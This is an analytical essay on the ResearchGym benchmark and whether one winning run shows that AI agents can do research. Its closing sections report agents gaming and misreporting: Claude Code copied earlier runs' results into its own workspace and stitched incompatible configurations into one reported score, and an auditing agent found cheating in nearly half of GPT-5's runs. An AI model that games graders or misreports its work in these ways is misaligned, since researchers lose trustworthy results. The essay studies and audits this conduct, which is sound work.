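# Do occasional strong results show that AI agents can do research?

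## The claim and the experiment behind it

A research agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line, a file editor and web search, in a loop to carry out a research task without human intervention. Machine learning is a convenient field for testing one because its experiments are usually programs and their outcomes are usually numbers. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) took the code behind five recent machine-learning papers, removed each paper's own method, and had an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5 try to beat the methods that remained. The agent succeeded in one of fifteen attempts, by 11.5%. That attempt also beat the removed method, which came from a spotlight paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). *ResearchGym* concludes that such agents "can occasionally produce strong results, suggesting nascent but genuine research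 capability".

It matters a good deal whether one attempt in fifteen can support that conclusion. AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones. If the models could also do the research, each generation might arrive sooner than the last and take over more of the work on its successor, a loop called recursive self-improvement. Forecasts of how fast AI will advance depend heavily on when this loop begins. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) puts the chance that a system able to automate all AI research and development appears in 2027 at a little under 50%.

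AI may already be helping to speed up its own development. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes an eleven-week investigation by METR, an independent organisation that assesses AI risk, inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the company's use of its own AI. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that share. A Romanian news report, Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, includes METR's caveat that AI cannot yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the essential stages of training a model.

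Evidence that AI speeds up a laboratory does not settle whether it can do research by itself. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, points out that this does not mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. His models still put the gain in a researcher's output above twofold, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Staff surveys are weak evidence too. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the company's survey of model use provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and framing. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (2026), based on an expert workshop, records disagreement over how far AI research could be automated. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI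 R&D yet?*, name the ability to conduct whole research projects as an obvious gap in what anyone has measured.

Builders of research agents have offered their own demonstrations. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) presents The AI Scientist, a system that generates ideas, runs the experiments and writes the paper. One of its manuscripts passed the first round of peer review at a conference workshop that accepts 70% of submissions. Garikaparthi and colleagues argue that such self-reported studies make agents seem more capable than they are, because systems do well on curated examples and then fail under systematic testing. When they ran a version of The AI Scientist on their own tasks, it could not score on most of them. They attribute this both to the system and to its poor fit with the tasks. For instance, its prompts told it to generate synthetic data, which makes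 no sense in a repository that comes with real datasets.

### What the agent receives

A repository is the folder of code and supporting files for a project. For a machine-learning paper, it typically holds scripts that fetch the datasets, code for the new method and the older methods it was compared with, and scripts that compute the scores. If all of this runs, another person can repeat the experiments, or try a different method and see how it scores.

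The starter repository in a ResearchGym task keeps everything except the new method. The strongest older method is the baseline, whose score the agent tries to beat. The removed method is the reference solution. Its published score is what expert authors achieved on the same problem, and ResearchGym treats it as a "soft upper bound" that is hard to reach but possible to exceed. The grader is a script that computes the official score from the agent's files, and the agent may call it during the run as well as at the end. In the paper's notation, a task is a triple, I = (R, T, g), where R is the repository, T is a written description and g is the grader. The description gives the research goal, the constraints, and a results table that lists the baselines and leaves a blank row for the agent's method.

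Scoring by script excludes theoretical and analytical work. The paper uses it anyway because the usual alternative is to have another language model judge the results, and it cites earlier studies in which such judges rewarded superficial novelty and their scores agreed poorly with how ideas performed when tested.

### From 1,387 papers to five tasks

The candidates were 1,387 papers that four leading 2025 conferences (ICLR, ICML, CVPR and ACL) had selected as orals, spotlights or highlights. The year matters because a model trained on a paper could reproduce its method, and GPT-5's training data ends in September 2024.

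GPT-5 did the first sorting. It read each paper and filled in a card with fields such as whether the code was public, whether the evaluation was objective and how much graphics-processor memory the experiments needed. The authors checked 100 of these extractions by hand. Filtering on the cards then removed surveys, theory papers, papers without public code or data, and papers whose experiments needed more than 24 gigabytes of memory, which left 90 papers.

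The authors chose five of the ninety themselves. They looked for scores that a script could verify, room for invention, experiments short enough to finish within the time limit, and a spread of fields. They report dropping some papers whose method improved on the baseline by only a point or two. Yet in two of the five they kept, continual learning and materials tokenization, the published gain on the main scores is under 1.5 points. In those two, an agent has very little room to beat the baseline without also beating the experts.

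Removing a method from a repository is difficult because traces of it remain in shared utilities, configuration files and option names. Two of the authors decided by hand what to remove. In the continual-learning repository, they left some code for low-rank adaptation, a general technique for fine-tuning a model with fewer computing resources, because the baselines depend on it. They accepted that this code might lead an agent towards similar ideas. To check that they had removed nothing else essential, they put the withheld methods back and reproduced the published scores with small deviations.

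The finished set has five tasks and 39 sub-tasks. A sub-task is one dataset or setting on which the method is scored. Each task's main score comes from its primary sub-task, which the agent is told to attempt first.

- Continual learning: teach an image classifier new classes in sequence, without storing old examples and without losing the earlier classes.
- Materials tokenization: split materials-science text into units for a language model so that chemical names and formulas stay whole.
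- Cross-modal retrieval: keep a search engine that matches images with text accurate when the queries differ from its training data.
- Time-series explanation: find which points in a series of measurements pushed a classifier towards its prediction, and in which direction.
- Replay buffers: give a program that learns by trial and error a better store of past experience to learn from.

The single success came on time-series explanation.

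### The conditions of a run

The main experiment used GPT-5 in a deliberately plain scaffold (the software that supplies a model's prompts, tools and memory). At each step the model reasoned about what to do next, called a tool and read the output, repeating this until it submitted its work or used up its budget. It could run shell and Python commands, search and edit files, and search the web. Runs lasting many hours produced more text than the model could use effectively, so at about 140,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads) the software had the model summarise its progress, cleared the history and restarted it from the summary. The agent's instructions were to propose novel hypotheses, survey the literature and keep improving its score until time ran out.

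Each task had three independent runs. Each run had a limit of 12 hours on a single NVIDIA A100 graphics processor and $10 for calls to the model. The average run spent only $4.31; the authors think model training took up much of the available time. A web search filter blocked 160 addresses connected with the papers and hid pages newer than a cutoff date, which the authors give as October 2024 in one place and 31 December 2024 in another.

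Garikaparthi and colleagues tuned the prompts and time limits on three separate development tasks to avoid fitting the scaffold to the test. They regard their results as a likely lower bound, since a more elaborate system might get better results from the same model. A larger budget alone may not help much, since the results did not improve when they gave the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10.

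### Four measures and the headline results

Classification accuracy and the returns of a simulated robot do not share a scale. To compare tasks, the authors use four measures:

- Normalized performance = agent's score ÷ reference solution's score. A value of 1.0 means that the two are equal.
- Best@k = max(s₁, …, sₖ), the highest score among k runs. Here k is 3.
- Completion rate = sub-tasks with a valid result ÷ all sub-tasks.
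- Improvement rate = runs that beat the baseline on the primary sub-task ÷ all runs.

The improvement rate was 1 in 15, or 6.7%. On average the agent completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks. Mean normalized performance was 0.39, and best@3, averaged over the five tasks, was 0.76.

That last number invites a generous interpretation, as if the agent at its best did three quarters as well as the experts. The baselines show why it should not. Dividing each baseline's published score by that of the reference solution puts the baselines on the same scale as the agent:

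| Task | Baseline | Agent, mean of 3 runs | Agent, best of 3 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| Materials tokenization | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| Cross-modal retrieval | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| Time-series explanation | 0.96 | 0.64 | 1.07 |
| Replay buffers | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| Average | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.76 |

An agent that returned every baseline unchanged would have averaged about 0.95. The agent's scores of 0.94 on continual learning and 0.96 on cross-modal retrieval are each below the baseline for its task, although they look close to expert level. The paper makes the same point about scores above 0.9. The improvement rate is therefore the most informative of the four measures for judging research, but it is based on a single event.

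Two features of the scoring make the other figures harder to interpret. When a task has two metrics, the reported score is generally the average of two ratios, so a large gain on one can hide a loss on the other. The winning 1.07, for example, averages 1.27 on one metric and 0.87 on the other. Missing results also lower a score just as bad ones do. No run on materials tokenization finished both datasets in the primary sub-task, which is probably why the best score there is only 0.49. Readers could mistake that score for a sign of a poor method, when half of the measurement was missing.

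By the authors' count, 12 of the 15 runs produced a valid score on the primary sub-task, so the agent could usually run an experiment and get it scored. But it almost never improved on the code it started from, and the quality of its work varied widely between runs of the same task. In continual learning, the best run reached 80.4% accuracy, while the three runs averaged 30.8%.

Garikaparthi and colleagues also ran two commercial coding agents, Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5, once per task and with twice the time and money. Codex averaged 0.62 and Claude Code 0.24, and neither passed a baseline on the scale used in the table above. The researchers' project page ranks the GPT-5 agent first with 76.3%, ahead of Codex with 62.1%, but it compares the GPT-5 agent's best of three runs with Codex's single run. If the ranking used the GPT-5 agent's mean of 0.39, Codex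 would lead.

The rates all come from 2025 models, which newer ones have since overtaken. But whichever model produces a rare success, there are the same two ways to infer ability from it.

On the first reading, the winning run is an early sign of an ability. The agent had no access to the reference solution and began from the same code as in its failed runs, yet it got a higher main score than the experts had published. It is hard to see how it could have done so with no capacity for research, and its unreliability looks like a defect that better models and scaffolds could reduce. On the second reading, the run is the best draw from a process that mostly fails. An agent that tries many variants against a grader, in three runs on each of five problems, will occasionally get a high score. If we pick out that score afterwards, we learn something about the number of tries but little about the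 agent. An ability should appear again when the agent repeats the task and should carry over to other problems, whereas after a lucky draw the score should fall back towards about 0.42, the average of the agent's other two runs on time-series explanation.

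## Deciding what would count as research capability

To choose between these two readings, we need to decide what an agent has to produce before we call it research, and how reliably it has to produce it before we call that an ability. It is better to decide both before going further, because the rest of the evidence is mixed enough to fit several standards.

### What makes a result a contribution

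Garikaparthi and colleagues describe research as a long process of proposing hypotheses, designing experiments, testing the hypotheses against the results and revising one's beliefs. That covers the work but not its outcome, since someone could do all of it diligently for a year and find out nothing. To judge the outcome of a machine-learning project, we can ask five things:

- Correctness: does the method do what its author claims?
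- Novelty: is the idea new, or has someone already published it, perhaps under another name?
- Generality: does it work beyond the case on which the author found it?
- Explanation: can the author say why it works?
- Significance: does it answer a question worth asking?

A scoring script can check part of correctness and little else. If the script is sound and nobody has tampered with anything, the score is right, but it may not support the conclusions people draw from it. The winning ResearchGym score averaged a gain on one metric with a loss on the other, and no script can determine which matters more to someone who wants to know why a classifier raised an alarm. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin call the difference between what a benchmark measures and the capability we care about an "operationalisation gap", and they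 think every benchmark has one.

Scripts can partly test generality by running a method on further datasets, as ResearchGym does with its sub-tasks, but they cannot show that the method would work on data nobody thought to include. The usual way to test an explanation of why a method works is an ablation, which involves removing one component and running the method again to see how far the score falls. A script can measure the drop, but a reader still has to judge whether the author's explanation accounts for it. Novelty depends on the published literature, which is outside the agent's files.

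Each ResearchGym question came from a paper that conference reviewers had already approved. The winning method may well answer a significant question, but even a flawless success wouldn't show that the agent can come up with such questions itself.

Any benchmark for discovery faces a deeper problem, because its builders have to specify in advance what success looks like, and nobody can specify a discovery in advance. Harding and Sharadin list novel scientific discovery among the "benchmark-resistant" capabilities because most humans do not have it and it is poorly understood. ResearchGym partly avoids the need to specify the discovery by setting a score to beat and leaving the method open. A high score then shows that the agent found something that works, but not what it found.

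We should not set the standard higher for machines than for people, who also publish narrow results with thin explanations. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the bias of scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence. To avoid this bias, we can require every contribution to be correct and novel, and let the other three criteria vary in degree as they do in human work.

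### When a success shows an ability

If the winning method passed all five tests, it would be a contribution, but we would still have to ask whether the agent is able to make contributions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) surveys theories of ability and includes an example from the philosopher Anthony Kenny. A hopeless darts player hits the bullseye once in a lifetime and cannot do it again. Kenny concludes that the player does not have the ability to hit the bullseye.

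Kenny was arguing against the theory that ability is a kind of possibility. Logicians write ◊A for "A is possible", and most logics of possibility include the principle

A → ◊A

or, in words, whatever happens is possible. If ◊A meant "the player is able to do A", the lucky throw would prove the ability. Defenders of the theory can drop this principle, since a weaker standard logic does without it. Kenny had a second argument, though, against a principle that even the weakest standard logic keeps:

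◊(A ∨ B) → (◊A ∨ ◊B)

If it is possible that A or B happens, then A is possible or B is possible. But when a pack of cards is spread face down, anyone can pick a card that is either red or black, while nobody can pick a red card on request, or a black one. So a person can be able to do "A or B" without being able to do either. One reply is that an ability requires success across a set of possible situations, not just one, which brings the theory that ability is the possibility of success closer to requiring reliability.

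The card example also applies to research agents. Suppose someone repeated the whole ResearchGym experiment many times, and the agent beat the baseline about once each time, always on a different and unpredictable task. The agent would have the ability to beat some baseline somewhere, but not the one on the particular problem a laboratory wanted solved.

In one sense, agents are also able to do whatever they do, just as someone who rolls a six was able to roll a six. The philosopher Alfred Mele calls this a simple ability, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and contrasts it with an intentional ability, which requires some control over the result. The ResearchGym agent plainly had the simple ability to produce a winning method on that occasion, and people who disagree about the result are disagreeing about whether it had the control that an intentional ability requires.

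Failures are no easier to interpret, because people sometimes fail at things they are able to do. A good golfer sometimes misses an easy putt, and we still think she can make putts like that one. Her miss is a counterexample to an old and natural theory, which holds that being able to do something means you would succeed if you tried.

In *Agents' Abilities*, Jaster (2020) argues that an agent has the ability to do something if and only if she does it in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to do it. The golfer has the ability because he would sink most such putts, and the darts player lacks it because he would miss nearly every throw. What counts as sufficient depends on the context. A very poor driver can truly say that she can drive when somebody needs a car moved across an empty car park, but not across a crowded city. So there is no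 fixed success rate above which an agent has research capability. One success in fifteen attempts could be enough for a problem that defeats most experts, but far too few for routine work.

Jaster also points out that we grade abilities in two ways. Reliability is how often the agent manages the thing at all, and achievement is how well she does it. A toy formula combines them:

SR = (m × R) + (n × A)

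Here SR is the overall success rate, R is the value for reliability, A is the value for achievement, and m and n are weights that depend on the context. Nearly all the weight goes on reliability for an archer and on achievement for a pianist. Sometimes only the pianist's best performance counts, however badly she plays the rest of the time. We tend to judge a hedge fund manager who usually loses but occasionally wins a fortune by the average result.

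The ResearchGym agent can look capable or incapable depending on these choices. It beat the baseline in 1 of 15 runs, so its reliability is about 0.07. Its achievement is 1.07 for its best run but 0.39 on average. Garikaparthi and colleagues describe their results as a "capability-reliability gap", which in Jaster's terms is a gap between peak achievement and reliability. On her account, reliability is usually part of an ability, so a very unreliable agent has less of the capability, rather than the full capability with a separate defect.

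The proportions in this theory cover possible situations, of which the fifteen runs are only a small sample. Some philosophers also reject the theory. Storrs‑Fox (2023) argues in *Graded Abilities and Action Fragility* that an ability's fallibility should not be identified with the proportion of tries that fail. Even if that is right, an experiment with agents can only provide evidence of an ability, and the proportion can still serve as that evidence.

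How much the failed runs should count depends partly on whether the agent lacked the ability to succeed or only the opportunity. A trained tennis player without a racquet or a court still has the general ability to serve but has no opportunity to use it. An agent that cannot install a software library, or that runs out of time, may be in the same position. General abilities also vary in range. A player who can serve only on a well-kept court with no wind has what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a local ability. If the ResearchGym agent could repeat its success on time-series explanation and nowhere else, it would also have a local ability, and "research capability" would be too broad a name for it.

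### From people to models

Theories of human ability usually refer to what a person intends or tries to do, but it is unclear whether a language model intends anything. Harding and Sharadin replace intention with the best explanation of the model's output. On their account, a model can do X if, under some set of background conditions (including the prompt and scaffold), it reliably succeeds at X whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output was directed at X.

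They want this definition to exclude coincidence, and they illustrate the problem with an imaginary model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random. UNIFORM could in principle produce any text, including a correct answer to any question, yet it has hardly any capabilities. They also imagine a man named Kevin who sorts genuine Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake because he has memorised the label of each one. Kevin is reliable, but he has shown only that he can recognise vases he has seen before.

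Harding and Sharadin propose changing a model's input to find out what it is doing. Suppose a model answers "57" when someone asks for 23 + 34. If it is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when the plus sign becomes the word "plus". A model that had followed an instruction to say 57 would fail the first check. For a research agent, the equivalent would be to alter the data so that the trick that worked before should no longer help, and see whether the agent looks for something else. Rewording the task description should not change how well it does. They admit that such tests have limits, since behaviour alone may fit several explanations and, for some tasks, every change to the input matters. Research may be one of those tasks, because a small change to a dataset can change which method works best.

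Under their definition, a model that fails with one prompt or scaffold may still have the capability if it would succeed reliably with another. A claim that GPT-5 has the capability could therefore still be true after fifteen bad runs in a plain scaffold, but those runs would be stronger evidence against a claim about that particular agent, scaffold included. The definition is still as strict about successes as Jaster's, because the model has to succeed reliably under at least one set of conditions. ResearchGym has not yet shown reliable success under any conditions.

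*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives another reason to interpret failures carefully. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what a system knows, from performance, what it does when tested. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but when researchers showed them objects that seemed to float without support, they stared longer, as if surprised. Their clumsiness had hidden what they knew. A failure can also reflect a real lack of competence. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, but their vocal tracts might be the reason, so researchers taught a chimpanzee named Nim sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which made it more likely that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

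ResearchGym removes one such obstacle by giving each agent a working software environment, so a missing library is less likely to be mistaken for a lack of research ability. The agents still have limited time and money, and the experts whose scores they had to match presumably took more than twelve hours to develop their methods. Firestone recommends putting human limits on machines, or machine limits on humans, before comparing the two. A fairer comparison here would give human researchers the same repository and the same twelve hours. Without it, we do not know whether one success in fifteen is poor by human standards, because researchers seldom publish their failed ideas.

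The distinction applies to successes too, since two systems can perform alike for different reasons. When a person does something difficult, we assume she can do many related things, because we know roughly what other abilities people with that skill have. The Inframethodology blog post *Performance and Competence* reports the roboticist Rodney Brooks's warning that we cannot generalise this way from a machine's performance. A doctoral student who beat a published method could almost certainly explain the baseline and why her idea helped. We would have to test an agent for each of these abilities separately.

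### What "genuine" and "nascent" could mean

With these distinctions in hand, the claim that agents show "nascent but genuine research capability" turns out to cover several different claims.

"Genuine" could mean that nobody faked the result. The agent did not alter the grader, copy the answer or use test data that it should not have used. The code and logs from a single run are enough to check this. If "genuine" means that the result was not lucky, one run is not enough, because the logs of a lucky run would also show no cheating. Someone has to repeat the task under the same conditions and compare the success rate with that of undirected trial and error.

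The most ambitious meaning is that the agent worked the way researchers do. It had a reason to expect the idea to work, tested that reason, and changed course when the results went against it. Repeated success does not prove this, since a program that mechanically tried thousands of settings might also succeed every time. The relevant evidence is how the agent arrived at its method, whether it can explain that method, and how it responds when the problem changes. A company that only wants better methods may not care how an agent finds them, although it will care if a mechanical search stops working on problems where each experiment is expensive.

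"Nascent" is equally ambiguous, since it could mean weak or rare. A weak capability would produce small, fairly dependable gains, like a beginner's modest improvements on easy problems. The ResearchGym results, with one clear win among many failures, fit a rare capability better than a weak one.

"Rare" can be defined more precisely using *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper about how models learn to reason. It sorts tasks by the probability that a model solves them. Below a tiny threshold, ε, success is practically impossible. Above a higher threshold, δ, set to exclude lucky guesses, the paper counts the model as reliably capable. Tasks between the two have highly variable results and lie at the frontier of what the model is learning. A rare capability would belong in this middle region, but one success can't show that it does, because a fluke with a probability just below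 ε will also happen occasionally if people test enough agents on enough tasks.

Calling a capability "nascent" most naturally suggests that it is starting to develop and will grow, so the word is partly a forecast. To support that forecast, researchers would have to run successive models on the same tasks, with the same budgets and scaffold, and find that the success rate rises. A result from a single model, however impressive, can't show whether the capability will grow quickly or stay rare for years.

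### One success or several

There is a good case for taking one success very seriously. A single verified example refutes the claim that language-model agents cannot beat expert methods. For harmful capabilities, Harding and Sharadin allow that one instance may be enough to cause concern. A method that works can also go on working for everyone who downloads it, even if the agent never repeats its success. If people can recognise the good result among the failures with little effort or expense, it makes sense to judge the agent by its best performance.

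Some successes are harder to dismiss as luck than others. A random dart throw sometimes hits the bullseye, but random changes to a codebase would almost never produce a method that outscores the experts, just as UNIFORM would almost never write a correct proof. The harder a result is to reach by accident, the more we can learn from a single instance about whoever reached it. This is the best argument for the optimistic reading, but its strength depends on the alternative explanation. An agent that types at random is not a serious alternative, but a skilled programmer that keeps the best of many familiar variations is a much more serious one, because it might get lucky fairly often.

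The case for requiring repeated success rests on what "capability" means. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a consistent pattern in a model's behaviour over groups of similar test items. It warns against diagnosing a weakness from one failed item, since the failure may be an accident of wording or of how the software read the answer. The same caution should apply to a single success, which could come from an agent that succeeds in a third of its runs, from one that succeeds once in a thousand, or from a quirk of one dataset that will never help again. If agents are to automate AI research, a laboratory must be able to give them a problem of its own choosing and have some idea of how many runs a solution will take, and a single success doesn't show that it can do either.

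So the two cases support different conclusions. One verified success is enough to show that an agent can produce such a result in Mele's simple sense. It is not enough to show a research capability, and that is what the ResearchGym authors claim. Their claim needs repetition, along with whatever further evidence the intended meaning of "genuine" and "nascent" requires:

| Reading | Test it must pass |
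|---|---|
| Genuine, as in not faked | The code and logs show no cheating, and someone else can reproduce the score |
| Genuine, as in not lucky | The agent succeeds again on the same task, more often than undirected trial and error would |
| Genuine, as in what researchers do | The agent can explain its method, and it adapts when the problem changes in substance |
| Nascent, as in weak | The agent makes small gains over the baseline fairly dependably |
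| Nascent, as in rare | Over many runs, the success rate is low but clearly above the rate for flukes |
| Nascent, as in growing | Later models succeed more often on the same tasks under the same conditions |

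## Checking that a strong score is real

The easiest of these readings to test is that nobody faked the result. But a score can mislead without being faked, for example if the agent started from better materials than the methods it competes with. We can find many of these problems by reading the paper closely and redoing its arithmetic before running any code.

### The two scores behind the headline

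ResearchGym uses the label "run 002" for the winning run on time-series explanation. The main dataset, PAM, contains time series of people's physical activity measurements. An explanation gives every reading an importance score.

Nobody knows the true importance of each reading in real data, so the grader uses an indirect test called cumulative prediction difference (CPD). It removes the readings that the explanation ranks highest, up to 10% of them, and adds up the sizes of the resulting changes in the classifier's output. Large changes suggest that the explanation found readings the classifier relies on, so a higher CPD is better. The changes are summed because readings can push the classifier in opposite directions. Suppose that removing one reading lowers the classifier's confidence from 0.8 to 0.6, and removing the next brings it back to 0.8. Comparing the start with the end would show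 no effect, but the cumulative change is 0.4.

The classifier can't work on a series with gaps, so the grader has to put something in place of each reading it removes. It runs the test once with the average value (average substitution) and once with zero (zero substitution). On two of the task's other datasets, Wafer and Freezer, every published method gets the same score both ways, probably because the average there is already zero. On PAM the choice decides whether the agent won:

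| | Average substitution | Zero substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 0.589 | 0.525 |
| Baseline | 0.448 | 0.573 |
| Reference solution | 0.463 | 0.602 |
| Agent ÷ baseline | 1.315 | 0.916 |
| Agent ÷ reference solution | 1.272 | 0.872 |

The agent beat both published methods by a wide margin under average substitution and lost to both under zero substitution. The normalized performance of 1.07 is the mean of the two ratios in the last row. The 11.5% gain is also a mean:

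Improvement over the baseline = (31.5% − 8.4%) ÷ 2 ≈ 11.5%

Garikaparthi and colleagues accidentally hide the loss on the project page. They list the agent's 107% as "Exceeded SOTA" (state of the art) and give the baseline as 0.573. That is the baseline's score under zero substitution, and the agent failed to reach it.

Averaging the two metrics is still reasonable, and the win doesn't depend on the exact method. If we average the raw scores before comparing, the agent beats the baseline by 9.1% and the reference solution by 4.6%. If we weight the metrics unequally, the agent beats the baseline when average substitution gets more than about 21% of the weight, and it beats the reference solution above about 32%. But the baseline is the better choice for someone who cares only about zero substitution, and the paper gives no reason to prefer one substitution to the other.

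The gain under average substitution, 0.141, is also about four times the reported spread in the agent's score, so noise in measuring this one method is unlikely to explain it.

The win covers only one dataset, because the winning run completed just one of the time-series task's seven sub-tasks. We don't know whether its method would have beaten the baseline on the other six.

Another run on the same task shows how partial results can mislead. Its CPD was 0.704 after about five hours, well above the winner's final 0.589, but had fallen to 0.357 by the ninth hour, when the run had finished all five folds (five different splits of the data into training and test sets). The early figure probably came from only some of the folds. Garikaparthi and colleagues report the winning score with a spread, which implies several folds, but they also write that only the other run "maintained consistent cross-validation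 coverage". Anyone with access to the files should count the folds behind the winning score.

### How the run produced them

The baseline is a method called Integrated Gradients. It starts from a neutral series, such as one made up entirely of zeros, and changes it gradually into the real one. At each step it measures how strongly the classifier's output responds to each reading. The importance of reading i is

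IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where x is the real series, x′ is the neutral one, α runs from 0 to 1 as one turns into the other, and f is the output that we want to explain.

The agent kept this calculation but replaced f with a different function for each metric. For zero substitution, f was the margin, which is the classifier's score for its chosen class minus its score for the runner-up. For average substitution, f was the probability of the chosen class. The agent also averaged over slightly noisy copies of the series, smoothed the importance scores over time, and set all negative scores to zero.

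This matters because the researchers credit the success mostly to the margin. According to their summary of the run, the margin rule produced the 0.525, which lost to the baseline, and the more ordinary rule produced the 0.589. So the idea that looks most inventive may have had little to do with the win, and the smoothing or the removal of negative scores might explain it instead. Garikaparthi and colleagues write that removing negative scores "directly optimizes for the CPD metric". This is legitimate because the task asked for a high CPD, but someone looking at the explanation might also want to know which readings counted against the classifier's answer. The paper does not include an ablation for this run.

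The run's scores also look more like one sudden jump than steady progress, although the researchers describe 13 attempts through which the agent "iteratively improved". In their table of eleven gradings, the score under average substitution began at 0.231, fell to 0.054 after 7 hours and 30 minutes, and was 0.126 after 8 hours and 10 minutes. The next entry, 71 minutes later, is the final 0.589.

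A jump in the score helps a checker decide where to look. Whatever changed in the last 71 minutes accounts for nearly all of the winning score, and it could be a better method, a repaired bug or a change in what the agent was measuring. A jump is not evidence of cheating, though. In one continual-learning run, accuracy rose from 12% to 93% of the baseline's when the agent fixed a numerical fault in its code.

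### Whether the comparison is fair

Beating a baseline is meaningful only if both scores come from the same test. One run on cross-modal retrieval shows how easily such a comparison can go wrong. In one sub-task, a system trained on one collection of photographs of people has to search a different collection using written descriptions. The agent's system put the right photograph first for 42.14% of the descriptions, compared with 33.5% for the best baseline and 37.3% for the reference solution.

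Garikaparthi and colleagues suggest that the agent's starting model may explain its apparent large win over the experts. The agent was meant to adapt two general models, CLIP and BLIP, but it started from IRRA, a model already trained to match people with descriptions. To find out how good the agent's own method was, the researchers would have to give the baselines the same starting model.

An even simpler explanation may be that the agent mixed up the labels of the two tests. Several baselines score about 42.2% when the two collections swap roles, almost exactly the agent's figure. Claude Code made this mistake in a run of its own, so this run is worth checking for it too, although the researchers do not report it. Either way, the result did not count as an improvement, because the run's combined score on the primary sub-task stayed below the baseline.

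The winning run may have a similar problem. The researchers attribute its success partly to the agent training two kinds of classifier, a recurrent network and a convolutional network, and combining the results. But CPD depends on the classifier as well as on the explanation. If a classifier's output swings widely whenever any reading changes, even a mediocre explanation will get a high CPD. The baseline's 0.448 comes from the original paper, and the standard classifier for the task is the recurrent one. The researchers don't report how well the baseline would do on the agent's classifiers.

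One piece of evidence against this worry is that a different run on the same task also switched to a convolutional classifier and scored only 0.180 under average substitution, so the switch doesn't automatically raise the score. Still, the most important comparison missing from the paper is Integrated Gradients run on the winning run's classifiers, which would take little compute.

### Joining results from different configurations

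Cross-modal retrieval works in two directions, from an image to its caption and from a caption to its image. Claude Code ran one configuration that found the right caption for 79.0% of images but the right image for only 0.1% of captions. Another configuration did the reverse, finding the right image for 79.26% of captions but the right caption for only 0.1% of images. Claude Code reported the 79.0% and the 79.26% as the results of a single method. The 79.26% would have beaten the reference solution's 70.3% on caption-to-image search. But neither configuration worked in both directions, so the researchers voided the result and counted it as zero in Claude Code's average.

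The winning run also used a different configuration for each of its metrics. Should the researchers have voided that too?

The winning run probably doesn't count as this kind of cheating, which the researchers' detection instructions define as combining results that need mutually exclusive settings. The two retrieval configurations were incompatible because each almost completely failed at the other's job, but it is possible to calculate two sets of importance scores for the same prediction.

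The two scores the agent reported also came from the same grading, though it could have mixed results from different attempts. An earlier attempt had scored 0.590 under zero substitution, enough to beat the baseline, but only 0.103 under average substitution. If the agent had reported that 0.590 with its final 0.589 under average substitution, it would have appeared to beat the baseline on both metrics.

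The result is acceptable but not fully convincing, because a person who wants to know why a classifier raised an alarm needs one explanation that doesn't depend on how a grader will test it. The combined score of 1.07 comes from a pair of rules, so someone would have to score a single rule under both substitutions to credit it with the win. The rule that got 0.589 would need about 0.39 under zero substitution to stay ahead of the baseline overall, and about 0.44 to stay ahead of the reference solution. The margin rule got 0.525, so these targets don't look out of reach, but the researchers do not report the test.

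Claude Code's score on continual learning also looks better than it is. The agent had a normalized performance of 0.985 and completed every sub-task, which puts it first among the three agents on the leaderboard for that task. But the baseline's normalized performance is 0.988, so Claude Code would have done slightly better by submitting the baseline unchanged.

### Looking for reward hacking

None of these checks would catch reward hacking, where an agent raises its score without doing the intended work. During early testing, for instance, Claude Code could not generate some data it needed for the time-series task, so it searched the computer, found the folders of earlier runs and copied their results into its own workspace. Garikaparthi and colleagues report that they closed this loophole before the final runs.

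To find such cases, they built an inspection agent by giving GPT-5 instructions for auditing a finished run. It reads the task description to determine what would count as an honest success. It then looks for signs that the experiments took place, such as training logs that progress at a realistic pace and saved models of a plausible size. It tries to trace each reported number to a log entry. It also compares the grading scripts with the originals, checks that no test data leaked into training, and searches the code for scores that the research agent hard-coded. Finally, it reads the research agent's messages for signs of whether a problem was an honest mistake or deliberate manipulation.

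The inspector then gives one of three verdicts:

| Agent | Runs | Pass | Suspicious | Needs review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 in the main scaffold | 25 | 10 | 11 | 2 |
| Claude Code | 7 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Codex | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 |

The researchers reviewed the verdicts by hand and found real cheating in every run the inspector had flagged as suspicious, so almost half of the main scaffold's 25 runs involved some kind of cheating. Some of those 25 runs were incomplete, and the paper doesn't give the number of flagged runs among the 15 that produced the headline results. The main scaffold's verdicts also add up to 23, not 25.

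Most importantly, the paper doesn't report the inspector's verdict on the winning run. The researchers studied that run closely and present it as an honest success, which is some reassurance, since they probably wouldn't have done so if the inspector had caught it cheating. But with so many flagged runs in the same scaffold, they should have stated the verdict. They have published the code and the full records of what the agents did, so outsiders can check for themselves.

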